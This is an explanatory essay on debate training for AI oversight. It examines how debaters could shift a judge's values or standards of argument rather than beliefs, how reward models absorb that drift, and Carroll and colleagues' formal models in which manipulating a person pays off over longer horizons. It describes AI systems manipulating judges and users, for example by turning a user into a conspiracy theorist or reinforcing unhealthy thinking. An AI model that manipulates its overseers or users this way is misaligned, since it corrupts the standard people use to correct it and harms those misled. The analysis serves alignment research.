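# How adversarial arguments can change the judges whose verdicts train an AI system

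## Debate training and the role of the judge

Debate is a method for training or testing AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The winner earns reward, so over many debates the systems get better at producing whatever the judge votes for. The judge's verdicts therefore set the training target, which is the standard a system earns reward for meeting.

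People change their minds when they hear arguments, and debate depends on this. But judging hundreds of debates may also change a judge's priorities or idea of what makes a good argument. The judge's later verdicts would then be based on a standard that the debaters helped to shape.

### Learning from people's preferences

Developers turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare candidate responses to a prompt, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

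This works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting images. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, and Irving and colleagues mention a robot doing a backflip. For still other tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for people to spot. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a rater who reads computer code and may have no idea whether it will run. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) adds the questions of whether an injury amounts to malpractice, which takes knowledge of both medicine and law, and how to design the best transit system, which takes more thinking than any one person can do.

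Raters who cannot see the flaw still have to choose, so they judge by other features, which Liu and colleagues list as length, persuasiveness and agreement with the rater's own views. The reward model learns these preferences along with the sound ones, and the language model learns to produce responses that match them. Collecting more ratings does not help much if most raters miss the same flaw. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

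One proposed solution is debate, in which developers train a second system to point out flaws in the first system's answer. The person then has the easier job of deciding whether the objection is sound.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
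4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater gains exactly what the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge works from a plain instruction, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a judge who wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It never covers Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. Irving and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because if both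 debaters play well, each chooses the strongest argument available, and the exchange that takes place is evidence of how the others would have gone. A short debate can then replace a body of argument too large for any person to read.

After training, developers can stop at step 2 and let the system answer directly. Its answers will still reflect what the judges rewarded, but users will have no debate to inspect.

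Debate training depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend every supporting statement and the opponent needs to refute only one. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with photographs that the debaters could see and the judge could not. Suppose the honest debater says that a green patch is a cat's eye. The liar, who is arguing that the photo shows a dog, calls the patch a blade of grass and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and enough training should lead them to that strategy.

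Irving and colleagues say that the claim is empirical. It can fail because of the arguments or because of the judge. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the assumption that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, as does every bad reply to that explanation, and so on. The judge must then recognise the explanation on hearing it. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's own dispositions. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust may end up with unbiased debates, while one who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed will train debaters to confirm it. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins verdicts by exploiting a judge's errors. Liu and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

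### Who actually gives the verdicts

Training takes more debates than people have time to judge. Irving and colleagues therefore use a reward model, which learns to predict people's verdicts from the debates they do judge, then judges most of the rest. They think the reward model can be less capable than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can check the reward model by showing the same debate to it and to a person and comparing their verdicts.

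That check treats the person's judgment as the standard. A mismatch could mean that the reward model is wrong or that the person's judgment has changed since they gave the original verdicts, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

Other developers train without human judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to debate mathematics problems against itself, writing a solution in one role and criticising it in the other. A weaker Gemini model served as a frozen judge, meaning that the researchers never updated its weights. They sampled its vote eight times per debate and rewarded each side with its share of the votes, so a solution that won six votes received 0.75 and the critique received 0.25. When they trained without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Adding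 a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. In early runs with no word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem.

A judge model with frozen weights is as easy to mislead in the last debate as in the first, because it retains nothing between debates. Human judges remember earlier debates, so how easily they are misled can change over time.

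### Consultancy

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer without opposition and the judge can ask questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the AI experts could read but the judges could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added a baseline in which the judge answers without AI help.

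Consultancy is a rough stand-in for ordinary preference training, where a system makes its case unopposed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In their experiments, debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%. The same comparison is useful for studying changes in the judge. A consultant argues for only one side, so if judges change after consultancy but not after debate, the opposing arguments probably prevented the change.

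### The judge as a fixed function

Most of the theory has no room for a judge who shifts. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, $H$, that reads a debate and outputs yes or no. With one system and no opponent, the question is whether some answer $x$ exists that $H$ accepts, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. With an opponent, Alice wins only if she has a move that $H$ accepts whatever Bob says in reply:

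$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". With enough rounds and perfect play, a judge capable only of quick computations can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, not as a prediction about people. Still, the argument works only if the same judge $H$ decides at the end of every line of play. In their one machine experiment, they likewise trained the judge, an image classifier, beforehand and then held it fixed. They argued that letting debaters remember earlier debates would not change optimal play, but they did not consider a judge who remembers earlier debates.

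Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the fullest formal version of the debate game. In their simplest model, the judge learns by starting with a probability distribution over ways the world might be and updating it correctly on each piece of evidence. But the judge is a parameter of the game, $J$, and does not control the measure of how far an answer falls short of the truth. For a question about restaurants, they suggest that this measure could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. A debater who changed the diner's tastes would change the measure, but their model includes no such move. They say that they do not analyse the human judge in detail.

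Let $\theta$ be the judge's state, which includes everything about the judge that affects a verdict, and let $J_\theta(t)$ be the probability that a judge in state $\theta$ gives the win to the first debater after reading transcript $t$. The judge enters the debate in state $\theta_0$ (the pre-debate judge) and leaves it in state $\theta_1$ (the post-debate judge).

Within a single debate, allowing the judge's state to change makes little difference to the mathematics. The starting state $\theta_0$ and the transcript $t$ together determine the final state $\theta_1$, so a theorist can still treat the whole process as one function. But that function may return a verdict that the judge would have rejected before the debate as a statement of what he or she wants. The next debate also starts from $\theta_1$. If $J_{\theta_1}(t)$ differs from $J_{\theta_0}(t)$ for the same transcript, and the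 difference lasts, the judge has drifted.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, AISI researchers Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) call alignment largely a human problem because human judgements enter at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system, and few people have studied how those judgements work. They name biased judgement and contested values as two of the bottlenecks. In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and co-organisers add that current methods optimise against a "fixed (if fuzzy) human target", although people's values vary with context and change over time.

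### Beliefs, values and standards of argument

The state $\theta$ has at least three parts that an argument can alter.

Debate has to alter the judge's beliefs about facts. In the holiday example, Bob recommends Bali, Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If nothing the debaters said could change what the judge believed about Bali, the judge would give the same verdict as on the opening answers alone. These changes in belief can go wrong. Bob may be lying about the two weeks, but somebody can check with the passport office. The lie would leave the goal, a good holiday for this person, unchanged and mislead the judge only about how to reach it.

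Now suppose that Alice doesn't mention the passport and instead persuades the judge that a holiday ought to be hard, something to look back on with pride. No fact about Alaska or Bali is in dispute. The judge now wants something different from a holiday, so a verdict for Alaska is right by the new values and wrong by the old ones. Checking facts, such as by calling the passport office, can't settle which values to use. If training rewards that verdict often enough, the system learns to serve the new values.

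A change in the judge's sense of what counts as a good argument is harder to notice than a change in the judge's opinions. A judge who has read fifty debates full of statistics might come to distrust any point without a number attached. That judge could hold the same views on holidays as before, yet every later debate, on any subject, would favour the debater with more numbers. If both debaters argue in this style, neither has a reason to warn the judge about it. Such a change can also undermine the central claim about debate, because a lie is easy to refute only if the judge accepts the kind of refutation that exposes it. The claim can therefore be true of the judge at the start of training and stop being true later.

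Real cases mix these together. Irving and Askell warn that values are hard to separate from facts about the world, and someone who learns how a farm keeps its animals may well come to weigh cheap meat differently. The people who proposed debate also did not want judges to stay exactly as they were. Irving and Askell define human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could talk people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and suggest that judges may get better with practice. They also expect well-trained debaters to try to change the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt if they are not. Whether a change in $\theta$ is a fault therefore depends on which state of the judge the system is supposed to satisfy.

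## Choosing whose verdict counts: the judge before, during or after the debate

Suppose an AI system has to answer people who describe worrying symptoms. It could give them full medical information or refer them to a doctor. A judge rates each answer out of ten for usefulness and for caution, then combines the ratings using a weight $w$ on usefulness:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{usefulness} + (1-w) \times \text{caution}$$

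Full information scores 9 for usefulness and 3 for caution. Referral scores 4 and 8. The judge starts with a weight of $w = 0.4$ on usefulness and $1 - w = 0.6$ on caution, so referral wins by 6.4 to 5.4.

The judge then hears several debates about how insulting it is to keep information from adults. No new fact comes up, but $w$ rises to 0.6, and full information wins by 6.6 to 5.6. Alternatively, $w$ stays at 0.4 and the judge learns from a debate that many patients never reach a doctor. The judge therefore lowers referral's caution score to 5, and full information wins by 5.4 to 4.6.

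| What happened to the judge | $w$ | Full information | Referral | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 | Referral |
| Values changed | 0.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | Full information |
| Learned a fact | 0.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 | Full information |
| Both | 0.6 | 6.6 | 4.4 | Full information |

Anyone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell the last three rows apart, even though the training target changed when the judge's values changed but not when the judge learned a fact.

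The difference shows up on other questions. A judge with $w = 0.6$ will also favour fuller answers about drug doses or legal trouble, where the number of patients who reach a doctor is irrelevant. In the last row the judge has drifted, but this verdict does no harm because full information would also have won at the old weight.

Developers therefore have to decide, before training starts, whose standard of helpfulness the system should serve. Otherwise, the voting procedure determines which standard it learns.

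### Five possible judges

The debaters have had no chance to influence the pre-debate judge, which is a clear advantage. But this judge also lacks any facts the debate would bring out, and so would, for example, keep sending patients to doctors without knowing that the patients never see them.

Pre-debate judgments are also less stable than they look. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six comparisons in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answers to a repeated comparison about 6–20% of the time on average, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. They changed more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. A single pre-debate verdict on a hard question may therefore differ from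 what the judge would usually say, so developers who want to use this standard should ask more than once.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. People like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two numbers carry the same information. They also express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. On this view, a developer who records $w = 0.4$ has partly created that number by how they asked. This weakens any claim that the pre-debate weight is the judge's true one, but not the claim that the debaters didn't influence it.

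In ordinary debate, the judge decides after the debate, when the judge has heard the objections to both answers and knows the most about the case. But by then the debaters have had the whole debate to shape the judge, so the judge's approval is weak evidence that the system did what the judge wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

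Developers could instead ask the same judge again a week later, when the excitement of the debate has faded and the judge may have thought of a reply that neither debater made. This comes closer to the goal of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where Irving and Askell expect direct answers to reflect mostly fast, intuitive judgment and would like to capture slow deliberation as well. But the judge starts reflecting from where the debate ended, with the examples the debaters supplied. Over the week, the judge may also become more convinced of a view picked up by accident. Irving and Askell's phrase "suitably corrected by reflection" doesn't specify which corrections count, and philosophers disagree about that.

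A fresh judge could decide from the established facts without hearing the debaters' arguments. Someone would check the factual claims made in the debate and pass on those that hold up to a new person from the same population, who would then decide. Of the available judges, this one most directly distinguishes a debate that turned up the fact about patients from one that only changed the first judge's values. If the new judge's weight is also about 0.4, he or she will choose full information in the first case and referral in the second.

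When a question is hard to check, it is difficult to decide which facts are established, and whoever picks them may end up picking the winner. Ten true facts about patients who never saw a doctor, with none about patients who misread what they found online, would push most people towards full information. A fresh judge who gets only facts also misses useful arguments. For example, a debater may point out that a judge trusts adults with detailed information about surgery but not about symptoms, and the judge may be right to reconsider. The fresh judge is also a different person, who might have started at 0.55, so developers would need to compare groups of judges.

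Using fresh judges who read the full debate protects against the effects of earlier debates, but not against persuasion in the current one. When Irving and Askell ran informal debates between experts, they showed the finished transcripts to other laypeople, partly so that nobody could spot the liar by facial expression. Those readers were new to the debate, but they read all of its arguments.

The last candidate is an idealised judge. Irving and Askell suggest imagining a judge who has been told of their biases, has all the knowledge in the world and has unlimited time to think. Alignment could then mean matching the answer the judge would give in that state, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This standard allows for the judge being wrong both before and after a debate. The other four candidates are still needed mainly because nobody can consult an idealised judge.

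Nobody can ask an idealised judge, though, and the idea may not pick out a single answer. Irving and Askell are unsure that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and they cite Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being trapped inside an error-prone shell. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises three problems. The first is indeterminacy. Suppose one idealised version of the judge spends a thousand years talking to patients and another spends them talking to doctors. They might settle on different weights, such as 0.7 and 0.3. The second is circularity, because choosing between the two versions takes values, which the idealised judge was supposed to provide. The third is passivity, because a person who defers to an imagined better self may be treating a choice as a discovery.

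### A model of people who change

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this choice. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A system finds itself in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward, and the function that sets the reward never changes. Carroll and colleagues allow it to change along with the person. They define a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) as

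$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

In a debate, the parts would be as follows.

- $S$ is the set of states. A state here is the question and the transcript so far.
- $\Theta$ is the set of states $\theta$ that the judge could be in, which covers mood as well as beliefs and preferences.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the statements a debater could make.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that statement $a_t$ leads to a given new transcript and a given new state of the judge.
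- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the value that a judge in state $\theta$ puts on that step.

The model has only one AI system, so the opponent must be part of the environment that $T$ describes. Each step is one statement, so the judge after a debate of $H$ statements is $\theta_H$, not $\theta_1$.

A judge in one state can evaluate what happens while he or she is in another. People do this all the time, for instance when they tell a friend to ignore whatever they say after their third drink. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected value by the standards of one state $\theta$ is what it earns on average when that state scores all $H$ steps:

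$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(\text{step } 1) + \dots + R_\theta(\text{step } H) \,\big|\, \pi\big]$$

The $\theta$ inside the sum stays fixed even while the actual person changes. A policy $\pi^*_\theta$ is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected value by that standard:

$$EU_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) = \max_\pi EU_\theta(\pi)$$ Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every state the person could reach:

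$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ there is some } \theta \in \Theta \text{ with } \; EU_\theta(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi')$$

Whatever policy the system follows, some version of the person would have preferred another.

Their main example is a man called Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, but as a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see them, so no policy is best for both versions of him. The medical case is ambiguous in the same way, because a judge at 0.4 wants referrals and a judge at 0.6 wants full information.

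Learning a fact also creates an ambiguity, at least formally, because $\theta$ includes beliefs and the judge who has not heard about the missing appointments still prefers referral. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function had changed when only a belief about the world had. But current methods of learning rewards from people mix beliefs with preferences, and a reward model trained only on verdicts would do the same. They mention evaluating every outcome as the person would with correct beliefs as a possible repair. If both judges know the fact, both prefer full information, by 5.4 to 4.6 and by 6.6 to 4.4, which removes the ambiguity. This repair is the formal counterpart of giving a fresh judge the established facts, and it also requires somebody to say which beliefs are correct.

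Where the ambiguity remains, developers have to choose a utility function $U(\xi)$, which scores a whole trajectory $\xi$ of transcripts, actions and judge states. Treating the judge's state as part of the environment doesn't remove this choice. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can reproduce any DR-MDP once somebody has chosen $U$, but their construction takes $U$ as an input.

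They also argue that no formula can settle every case. Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad it nudged her and wants it to do so again, even for times when she is tired. Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. Any $U$ that depends only on this structure has to treat the two cases alike. In the medical case, $w$ might rise to 0.6 because the judge listened to patients or because a debater flattered the judge for being open-minded. The scores would be identical, so distinguishing these changes requires criteria for how they came about.

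### Eight rules for a verdict

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a different choice of whose evaluation counts. The table gives a debate rule for each. $R_\theta$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing.

| Notion | What the system maximises | Rule for debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | The judge scores each statement on hearing it, and the higher total wins. |
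| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | The judge votes once, after the last statement. |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | The judge's standard from before the debate decides. |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta$ | Similar judges who heard no debates decide, including any changes of mind they had anyway. |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, if judges change only as they would under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | The judge scores each statement, but developers allow only debaters who leave judges as they would have been without debates. |
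| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the current step only | Each statement earns the judge's immediate score and nothing for its later effects. |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ | One chosen standard, $\theta^*$, decides throughout. |
| ParetoUD | No single sum | A debating policy passes only if every state the judge could reach rates it at least as good as doing nothing. |

Two of these rules rely on the judge during the debate. Real-time reward adds up the scores people give each moment as they live through it, which assumes that a 10 from the judge now is worth the same as a 10 from the judge an hour ago. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where this assumption leads to a bad outcome. In the original state, a person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In the altered state, the same person gives 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone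 in both states, but the system still scores higher over time by keeping them in the altered state, where even the worse option gets 20 points a step. In debate, the equivalent would be a debater who made the judge score that debater's kind of argument more generously.

Myopic reward removes the incentive for such long-term projects, but not for anything that works at once, as flattery often does. Carroll and colleagues compare it to clickbait, which gets clicks right away but makes readers trust the site less over time.

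Final reward corresponds to the ordinary vote at the end of a debate. Carroll and colleagues think it is closest to standard RLHF, because raters judge a response only after reading all of it. They consider it the notion most open to influence, because the person's earlier views don't count.

Their comparison with RLHF assumes that raters return to a common starting state before each new item, and judge drift violates that assumption. If the judges' weight moves from 0.4 to 0.6 over some months, a reward model trained on all their verdicts learns a blend. With equal numbers of early and late verdicts, the blend might be 0.5, where the two medical answers tie at 6.0 each, though perhaps no judge ever held that view. Carroll and colleagues class such a fixed mixture as a privileged reward, but here nobody would have chosen it.

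Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both use people who have not met the system as the baseline, which allows for the fact that people change their minds anyway. But it also means the system cannot help anyone improve on what would have happened without it. If the judge would never have heard about the missing appointments outside the debate, the natural shifts rule gives them no weight. The constrained rule is stricter, and in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, it prevented the system from doing anything. Applying it literally to debate would forbid any debate that taught the judge something. It makes sense only if developers apply it to values and leave beliefs free to change, so they must measure the two separately.

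How good a privileged standard is depends on which one developers choose. It could be an expert panel, an approximation of the idealised judge, or a document. Anthropic uses a document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* defines helpfulness in terms of people's immediate wants, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing, and explicitly excludes merely pleasing the user. A debater cannot change a document by persuasion, and although Anthropic expects to revise it, readers can compare the published versions.

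The document still leaves the balancing to judgment. It compares a good assistant to a friend with a doctor's knowledge who speaks frankly, without "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". This comparison leans towards full information but doesn't set $w$ at 0.5 or 0.7. The judge has to choose the number, and a debate can still change that choice.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD themselves, to avoid having to choose one state. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every state expects at least as much from it as from doing nothing:

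$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

ParetoUD selects a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one state's standards and at least as good by every other state's.

The result depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If people with symptoms would get a referral from a phone line without the system, full information fails because the judge at 0.4 prefers the referral, and nothing changes. If they would get no answer, and both judges think either answer is better than none, then both answers pass. Neither dominates the other, so the rule doesn't determine which one to give. Carroll and colleagues give a similar case of someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All the person's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system is allowed to push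 the person toward either career.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this caution does. Irving and Askell believe that a safe fallback usually exists, because a system can delay a potentially catastrophic decision while people gather more data. Askell and colleagues write that, from Anthropic's perspective, unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". Irving and Askell seem right about decisions that could end in catastrophe, but doing nothing carries an obvious risk for someone with chest pain who will never get an appointment.

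### How the initial judge locks in mistakes

Carroll and colleagues show two ways in which a system trained on initial reward can still have an incentive to manipulate people, even though it gets no credit for pleasing the person it has changed.

One risk is lock-in. In one hypothetical case, developers learn a user's preferences once, then train a therapy chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations. If the user starts out endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will encourage it, even if the user would otherwise have come to question it. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers ask him, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he loses interest. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may just say he likes things as they are.

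In a debate version, developers might train a reward model to decide cases as the judges would have decided them before any debates, with $w = 0.4$ and a caution score of 8 for referral. A debater gains nothing by bringing up the missing appointments, since the pre-debate judges didn't know about them. The system learns to refer everyone. Its users get used to referrals and hear few arguments against them. When the developers recruit new judges from those users, the new judges may well prefer referrals too, and the developers will take this as confirmation. Bringing in new judges helps only if they formed their views without the system's influence.

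The other failure is that a standard fixed at the start can still reward a system for changing someone, when the change is a by-product of giving that person what they first asked for. It can also leave the person worse off by every later standard. Carroll and colleagues borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he hates it.

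The pre-debate judge can still be useful. The danger grows the longer a standard stays in force and the less the judge knew when setting it. Letting in new facts addresses the judge's ignorance about the world, but not poor values the judge already had.

### Unwanted influence or too much caution

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either permits influence people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. Designers must either limit the system to changes that every version of the person would welcome, or make a moral judgment about which influence is acceptable and risk getting it wrong.

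Carroll and colleagues use small invented cases, which prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would fail in practice. Even assuming complete knowledge of everyone's preferences, they found no neat answer, so better data alone will not remove the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

Later authors have mostly accepted the difficulty and looked for other ways to handle it. Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how a person's preferences develop instead of looking for the right moment to measure them. That development should be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and it should leave people more capable. They also separate short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. This could help anyone studying judges, since a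 judge who has come to want longer answers this week may not have changed any deeper commitment. But developers who require endorsement on reflection still have to decide which version of the judge does the reflecting, and when.

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a related proposal by Klassen and colleagues (2024) to measure people's satisfaction over a whole course of events rather than their satisfaction with single outputs. For debate, this would mean asking judges at several points and combining their answers, and someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the same dilemma for AI companions, which may have to choose between what users want now and what would benefit them in the long run. It acknowledges that distinguishing legitimate change from undue influence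 remains hard in practice.

Keswani and colleagues make the most practical suggestion, which is to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. They argue that the right standard depends on why a person's answers changed, and they found that choices alone rarely reveal this. Some of their participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If these people were working out what mattered to them, a system should follow their later answers, but not if they were getting tired.

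Debate judges could do this by rating usefulness and caution separately and stating the weight $w$ before and after the debate. Developers can then recalculate the verdict using the old weight and the new, checked facts. If the recalculated verdict matches the judge's actual vote, the result doesn't depend on any change in the stated weight, and developers can reward it. If the two differ, as they do when $w$ has risen to 0.6 and no new fact has come up, developers can hold back the reward until people outside the debate have decided which weight should count. This applies ParetoUD's caution only to disagreements about values.

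The method depends on accurate ratings. Real judges do not have an explicit weight like $w$ in mind, and a change in their values can affect the other scores instead. For example, a judge who has come to prize openness might leave the weight at 0.4 but lower the caution score for referral from 8 to 5, reasoning that withholding information is never really cautious. The recalculation would then treat this change in values as something the judge had learned about the world, unless someone asked the judge which fact had prompted the new score.

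## Finding where training rewards changing the judge

Debate training is a loop in which debaters argue, a judge votes, the votes update the debaters, and the updated debaters make new arguments. At each step, developers can ask what a debater would gain from changing the judge.

| Step in the loop | What a debater gains by changing the judge |
|---|---|
| A judge hears a debate and votes | The verdict in that debate |
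| The same judge hears later debates | Later verdicts, if the change favours the debater's side and the debater's reward covers those debates |
| Developers fit a reward model to the verdicts | Nothing more, but the reward model copies the change |
| Debaters train against the reward model | Nothing, because no person is listening and only the reward model's errors are open to exploitation |
| Developers refit the reward model to newer verdicts | Nothing more, but the training target moves to wherever the judges now are |

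### Within one debate

In a single debate, the debaters' whole job is to change the judge's mind, and they get the same reward however they do it. The judge in the medical example starts with a weight of 0.4 on usefulness and scores referral 8 for caution. A debater arguing for full information could win by showing that many referred patients never see a doctor, if this leads the judge to lower referral's caution score below about 6.3. The debater could also win by persuading the judge to raise the weight on usefulness above 0.5, without offering any new fact. Training strengthens whichever method wins more often.

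The debater for referral has a similar choice once the judge has learned about the missing patients and lowered the score to 5. That debater can dispute the fact or persuade the judge to lower the weight below about 0.29. If the fact is true and easy to check, the debater can only appeal to values.

Irving and colleagues expect losing debaters to gamble. A Go player who is behind often starts a large fight, because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. A losing debater might look for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, but might also lie. Trying to change the judge's values is a similar gamble. Irving and colleagues suggest replacing the win-or-lose verdict with a score between −1 and 1, so that a risky move loses reward if it makes the average outcome worse.

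A drawback of graded rewards is that they reward any added persuasion, even when it doesn't change the winner. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) set each speech's reward to the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. Under that rule, raising a judge's confidence from 60% to 80% increases the reward by a third, though the same side wins either way.

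An opponent can object when a debater tries to change the judge's values, but the objection earns reward only if it wins votes. A judge who has already accepted the change may not see anything wrong with it.

### Over many debates with the same judge

Carroll and colleagues use the case of Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, to show how influence can pay off over time. Their system maximises real-time reward, so Bob scores each step by the standards he holds at that moment. The first time the system shows him conspiracy theories, he still dislikes them and the system earns −100. He then becomes a conspiracy theorist, and each later step earns 100. Over $H$ steps, influence yields

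$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

If doing nothing earns $d$ per step, influence pays when

$$100(H-2) > dH$$

With $d = 0$, the two policies earn the same over two steps, and influence earns more over three or more. Carroll and colleagues set $d = 10$ in the matching case of Diana and her AI trainer. Influence then earns 0 over two steps while the other policy earns 20, but over three steps it earns 100 while the other earns 30. Any value of $d$ from 0 to 33 gives the same threshold, consistent with their statement that influence is optimal for every horizon longer than two steps.

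The system gives up reward once to change the judge, then receives more reward at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible states and cannot return to the original one. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, changing the person yields more total reward over a long enough horizon. A larger initial loss only increases the number of steps needed to recover it.

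The benefit of influencing judges can fade, since they may tire of a style that once impressed them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influencing a person earns a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 at every step. Influence earns more in total only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, so shortening the horizon can remove an incentive to influence or create one. They add that a single change of horizon can remove one such incentive and create another. For example, YouTube tested longer horizons to discourage clickbait, but a recommender that plans further ahead might also learn to make users addicted.

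If each debate counts as one step, $H$ is the number of debates whose verdicts affect the reward for what a debater says now. In ordinary debate training $H$ is 1, because the reward for a debater's statements depends only on the verdict in that debate. $H$ is larger if developers reward a debater for its results over a series of debates with the same judge.

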